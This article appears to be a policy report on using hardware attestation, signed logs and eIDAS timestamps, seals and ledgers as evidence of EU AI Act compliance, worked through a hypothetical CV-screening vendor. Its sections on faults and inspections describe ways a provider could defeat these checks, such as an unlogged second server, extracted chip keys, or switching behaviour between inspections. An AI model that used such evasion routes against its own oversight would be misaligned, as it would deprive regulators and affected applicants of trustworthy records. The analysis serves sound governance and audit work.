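If the bill passes and the Commerce Department chooses to verify a chip's location through signals from the chip, officials will still have to act on those signals. A chip sold to Malaysia may stop responding because someone has smuggled it out of the country or because its owner has unplugged it. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to find out which, but it has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

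## Which requirements hardware evidence could help to prove

The AI Act doesn't require providers of high-risk systems to supply hardware evidence, and it doesn't expressly credit those that do. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the articles on logs, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment and market surveillance don't mention remote attestation or trusted execution environments. Where they mention hardware, they require a description of it. The instructions for use must list the hardware resources a system needs, and the technical documentation must describe the hardware on which the provider intends to run it.

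Article 42 of the EU AI Act comes closest to recognising hardware controls as evidence of compliance. If a high-risk system has a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme listed in the Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate for the chip alone wouldn't be enough, because the AI system itself must be certified. The presumption doesn't cover logs or human oversight.

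The European logging standard might still give hardware a role. The draft has a clause on log protection, but no heading in CEN-CENELEC's contents list mentions hardware. Its requirements include content from three other standards, on quality management, logging and risk management. NIST's framework and the EU's Code of Practice are voluntary, so neither can require a company that hasn't adopted it to supply hardware evidence.

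RAND repeats a claim by ModelOp, a company that sells AI governance software, that attestations help companies to "fulfill regulatory reporting obligations". In that passage, an attestation is a document that records the approved use of a model, and a manager could sign it without any special hardware. If a vendor advertises "attested compliance", a buyer should ask who or what signed the statement.

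### How it could still count under the AI Act

Harmonised standards are optional, so a provider may choose to use hardware to comply. If it doesn't apply the standards in full, or they don't cover a requirement, Article 17 requires it to describe the means it uses instead. The CV vendor could write that a security module signs every log entry and that its servers attest the model version. It would have to persuade the authority that this gives an appropriate level of traceability.

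That could become harder if the Commission writes "common specifications", which Article 41 allows when standards arrive late. A provider that departed from them would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent. A face-recognition vendor that replaced the standard method with its own would also need a notified body, so it would do better to use hardware evidence in addition to the standard method.

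Hardware evidence can also go into the technical documentation. Annex IV requires test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because the signer must be a person, an employee would still have to sign the report and attach the chip's statement.

The provider must keep this documentation for ten years, and the cryptography may not last that long. Ansari notes that when an algorithm built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. Anyone who breaks the chip's signature algorithm in 2035 could forge an attestation dated 2028. An outside timestamp from 2028 would show that the genuine attestation existed before the break, provided the vendor renewed the timestamp with a newer algorithm in time.

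Article 16 requires a provider to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. The vendor could include signed statements in its answer, but the authority doesn't have to accept them. The authority could also ask to test the model on its own secret set of CVs in a protected area, since Article 74 allows remote technical access to the data sets and documentation where appropriate. Good results might delay a demand for the source code, which an authority can obtain only as a last resort.

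The file might go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order the company to retain data and can appoint independent auditors. The AI Office would normally supervise a large AI developer that sold a CV screener built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a vendor that bought the model from another company.

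Auditors can use hardware evidence too. In the notified-body procedure, the assessor may ask for further evidence or tests, and an employer can ask for the same in a contract. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that verifiable audits could prove compliance and build trust between developers, auditors and governments. It also cautions that models may change more often than auditors examine them, and that heavy computing requirements could limit the method to a few critical systems. The speed measurements on newer chips have weakened the objection about computing requirements, but a vendor that changes its model monthly would still need a new test each month.

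Schnabl and colleagues point out that the method can also prevent honest mistakes, such as a company mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use it in court after an accident to prove that an auditor had examined the model driving the car.

### Timestamps, seals and ledgers in court

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, prevents courts from rejecting an electronic document as evidence merely because it is electronic. A judge could therefore consider a chip's signed statement even if it had no special status, and would decide how much weight to give it.

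The regulation gives more weight to evidence from qualified trust services, which national authorities supervise. An electronic seal is roughly a digital signature made by a company rather than a person. Under Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals* (2024), a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and come from the stated source. A qualified timestamp creates a presumption that its date and time are accurate and the attached data are intact, according to Better Regulation's *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps* (2024).

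A chip's own signature normally won't count as a qualified seal, which needs a certificate from a qualified provider and an approved signing device. The CV vendor can instead send the hash of the chip's statement to a qualified timestamping service. If an applicant later alleges that the vendor wrote the statement after she complained, the court will presume that the timestamp is correct, and she will have to produce evidence against it. However, the timestamp can't show whether someone used a stolen chip key to forge the statement before it was timestamped.

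Seals can also help the applicant. If the vendor puts its qualified seal on a log entry showing a score of 41, it can't easily claim later that the entry came from somebody else.

Since its 2024 amendment, eIDAS has also covered qualified electronic ledgers. Records in such a ledger are presumed to be intact and in the correct chronological order. A qualified provider must run the ledger, and any later change to the data must be immediately detectable. The vendor could deposit only its daily log heads there, which would keep personal data out. The presumption would then cover the heads, and the vendor would connect the full log to them through its hash chain or Merkle tree.

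Vendors may struggle to find a provider for now because the standards for these ledgers are new. The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2025/2531* (2025), the Polish text of the rules setting reference standards, dates from December 2025, and CEN's *Policy and security requirements on trust services on electronic ledgers* (2026) is newer still. A timestamp is the simpler choice. If one cost 10 cents, stamping a head each evening would cost €3.10 for all of January, while stamping every score separately would cost €5,000 a day.

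### Evidence for each requirement

The table lists six things an authority might want the CV vendor to prove. The security key in the last row is a small device that signs an approval when its holder touches it.

| Requirement | Hardware evidence | What it proves | What remains to be shown | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system recorded events | A module numbers and signs each application on arrival | The module received these applications in this order | Every application reached the module | On sale; German tills use similar modules |
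| Nobody altered the log | Signatures with a counter, and heads deposited outside | The log matches the deposits | The entries were true when the system wrote them | On sale |
| The vendor deployed the version it tested | An attested server that signs each score | The tested model produced these scores | No other machine made decisions, and nobody stole the key | On sale, but weak against an owner with physical access |
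| A test result is genuine | A test in a protected area, with hashes of the model and test | This test gave this result for this model | The test was relevant and its data representative | Prototypes and trials |
| The stop function works | A relay, with a signed record of the stop order and the last score | The system stopped that day, in that time | It works in other conditions, applicants come to no harm, and someone will use it | Relays are mature; the signed record needs custom work |
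| A competent person oversaw the system | A security key for each overseer | Someone with that key approved the decision | Who held the key, and her competence, authority and attention | On sale |

The hardware evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. A chip can hash a log or a model, but not a recruiter's judgement. Training certificates, interviews and planted test cases would show more about her competence than a signature would.

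Commercially available controls may not withstand a determined cheat. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially, but Ansari found them ready only if the deployer cooperates and the users have limited skills and resources. He rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. By "deployer" he means whoever serves the model to users, so a vendor that hosts its own CV screener would count, although the AI Act calls it the provider. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 and agreed on five, which gives the ratings some support, though the sample is small.

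The hardware in the table is therefore better at detecting carelessness than planned fraud. It would probably detect that an engineer had installed version 4.2.0 by mistake, but it might miss fraud by an owner with a laboratory and several months to extract a key.

### A compliance file for the CV screener

Suppose the vendor prepares a file for January 2028, the month after the high-risk duties begin. It contains three kinds of hardware evidence.

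Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. In November 2027 the vendor timestamped a document that set a limit of 0.05 for the gap between men's and women's rejection rates. A week later it tested version 4.2.1 in protected hardware and got a gap of 0.01. The timestamps show that the vendor didn't choose the limit after seeing the result. In January the live server attested to the same model hash and signed each score, which links the scores to the version that was tested.

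Every evening the vendor deposits the log's head and the number of entries with a timestamping service. By the end of January it has made 31 deposits, covering 1.55 million entries.

The stop test begins at 10:00 on Tuesday 11 January, when an employee presses the stop button in front of an outside witness. The signed log shows the last score two seconds later, and the relay cuts the server's connection after 30 seconds. During the 20-minute test, about 694 applications wait in the employers' recruitment software. The witness checks that no rejection emails go out, that the screener doesn't restart by itself, and that all the waiting applications get a score afterwards. The witness and the responsible employee sign the report.

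An inspector could check much of this file in an afternoon. She would compare the model hash across the test result, the server's attestation and a sample of log entries. She would recompute several heads from the log and compare them with the deposits. To check the stop test, she would look for the gap in the scores and ask the employers whether their waiting applications had arrived.

The file would also help with the applicant who complains in March. The vendor can show that version 4.2.1 gave her 41 points on 14 January and that nobody has changed the entry since it was deposited that evening. But Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. A valid signature on "41" doesn't explain why her experience earned so few points, so the employer would have to find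 that out some other way.

### Three faults in the screener

Now suppose that the vendor secretly sends 800 applications a day to a second server, which rejects them without a log entry. Every signature in the file is valid, and only the employers' own figures show that entries are missing.

Even then, no single employer is likely to notice. If 800 applications go missing each day across 500 employers, each employer loses on average fewer than two out of about 100. An employer might assume these were duplicates or withdrawn applications. An authority that added up all the employers' figures would see a shortfall of 1.6 percent every day, which is much harder to explain. That comparison, like a rule that refuses unsigned scores, fails if an employer takes part, for example by discarding older applicants' CVs before they reach the screener.

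The file is less helpful when the vendor runs the same model it tested but the model is biased. Suppose the screener rejects 84 percent of applicants over 50 and 80 percent of the rest. If 10,000 of the day's applicants are over 50, that is 400 extra rejections a day. The vendor tested only for a gap between men and women, so the file correctly shows that the model passed that test but has no result for age. A careful inspector would notice that the test script left age out, but she would have to run another test to find the bias.

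Article 77 offers a way to get such a test. If the documents aren't enough to show whether discrimination occurred, a public body that enforces equality law can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system. The hardware evidence then ties the model under test to the scores from January, so the vendor can't blame a different version. The vendor can also list every application that the faulty version scored.

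The file reveals more about a recruiter who approves everything. Suppose an employer requires her to approve each of its 80 daily rejections with a security key. According to the log, she approves all 80 in four minutes, or one every three seconds, and reverses none in 21 working days. If 1 percent of those 1,680 rejections were wrong and she caught a third of the errors, the chance that she would reverse none would be less than 0.4 percent.

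That would be strong grounds for an investigation, but the 1 percent error rate is an assumption. If the screener made only one mistake in 10,000 rejections, a month without reversals would be normal. Somebody has to reread a sample of the CVs to estimate the actual rate. The recruiter could also hide her inattention by pressing the key once every two minutes while doing other work, and the hardware would still sign those approvals.

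### Costs, secrets and false assurance

For a vendor of this size, the computing costs are small. If it spends €100,000 a year on servers and protection slows them by 3 percent, the slowdown costs about €3,000 a year. If it updates its software every week and somebody spends half a day checking and approving each new hash, the work takes 26 days a year, which costs €20,800 at €800 a day. Updating less often would save money, but delaying security patches to avoid the paperwork would make the system less safe.

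The risk of depending on the chipmaker is harder to assess. For instance, the maker may stop supporting a chip before the vendor's ten-year duty to keep documentation ends. Researchers have tried to identify a model without trusting a chip. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a protocol that derives an identity signal from a language model's internal values to show that a particular model produced a particular output. SVIP might supplement attestation, but it can't show which other programs were running.

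Hardware can reduce the exposure of secrets. An authority can receive a signed test result without taking away the model or thousands of CVs. This suits Article 78, which allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need. But new evidence can also expose information. If the CV vendor published the number of log entries every evening, competitors could follow its sales. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use poorly designed hardware controls to expand surveillance. The vendor could sensibly publish only the heads and give the counts and records to authorities that need them.

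Hardware evidence can also give false assurance, because checking that a signature is valid is easier than designing a fair test. An employer might see "hardware-verified" in a brochure and stop asking whether anyone had compared results by age. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore adversaries can create a false sense of security and delay stronger measures. One remedy is to print the test's limits beside its result. For the January file, the statement could read: "Version 4.2.1 passed a test for differences between men and women. Nobody tested for age."

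Hardware evidence would mainly help parties check each other without sharing all their secrets. The gain is modest between an EU authority and a CV vendor, because the authority can already demand documents, data sets and logs. It is larger between companies. A vendor that buys a model from a large AI developer has no right to inspect the developer's servers, but if every answer came with a signed model version, the vendor would know when the model had changed.

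In principle, rival developers or states would gain the most from hardware evidence. O'Gara and colleagues argue that companies and countries may race ahead if they suspect others are breaking the rules, and that verifiable assurances could make this less likely. But states also have the best laboratories for attacking chips. Hardware evidence is therefore most practical today between commercial parties that use servers owned by a third company, which has little reason to help either of them cheat.

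### Inspections, outside custody and whistleblowers

Several cheaper measures would catch some of the same faults. The table compares three of them.

| Fault | Unannounced inspection | Outside custody of the log | Protected employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second server without a log | Inspectors can trace where the employers' CVs go | The custodian needs the employers' counts to notice | Can report it if she knows about it |
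| Biased model | Inspectors can test pairs of CVs | Preserves the scores, but not the applicants' ages | May have seen internal test results |
| Recruiter who approves everything | Inspectors can watch her work | Preserves the times of her approvals | Colleagues may know |

Inspection needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour. An authority with five inspectors, each working 200 days a year, can make about 166 visits a year if each visit takes two inspectors three days. A vendor could also comply during the visit and turn the second server back on afterwards. Signed records would help cover the time between visits, and inspectors could use them to decide which sites to visit first.

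Outside custody can mean depositing either the heads alone or a copy of the whole log. Heads expose changes, but they can't restore a log the vendor has deleted. If the vendor claims a disk failed, the authority will know that 1.55 million entries existed in January but won't be able to read them. A full copy solves this problem but gives another company applicants' data, so the vendor should encrypt the copy and have someone independent hold the key.

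An employee can reveal things that no signature covers, such as a manager's instruction to keep age out of the tests. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report what they learn at work, to reports of breaches of the Act. The article costs the vendor almost nothing, but nobody can plan when an employee will come forward, and she may not recognise discrimination when she sees it. Good records make her report easier to check. If she says that the vendor switched models on 3 February, an inspector can compare the attestations from the days before and after.

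A vendor with a limited budget should start with daily timestamped deposits and a witnessed stop test, since neither needs special chips. It should then pay for an independent fairness test that includes age. Attested servers are worth adding when a customer, authority or supplier has a specific reason to doubt which model is running and can check the attestation.
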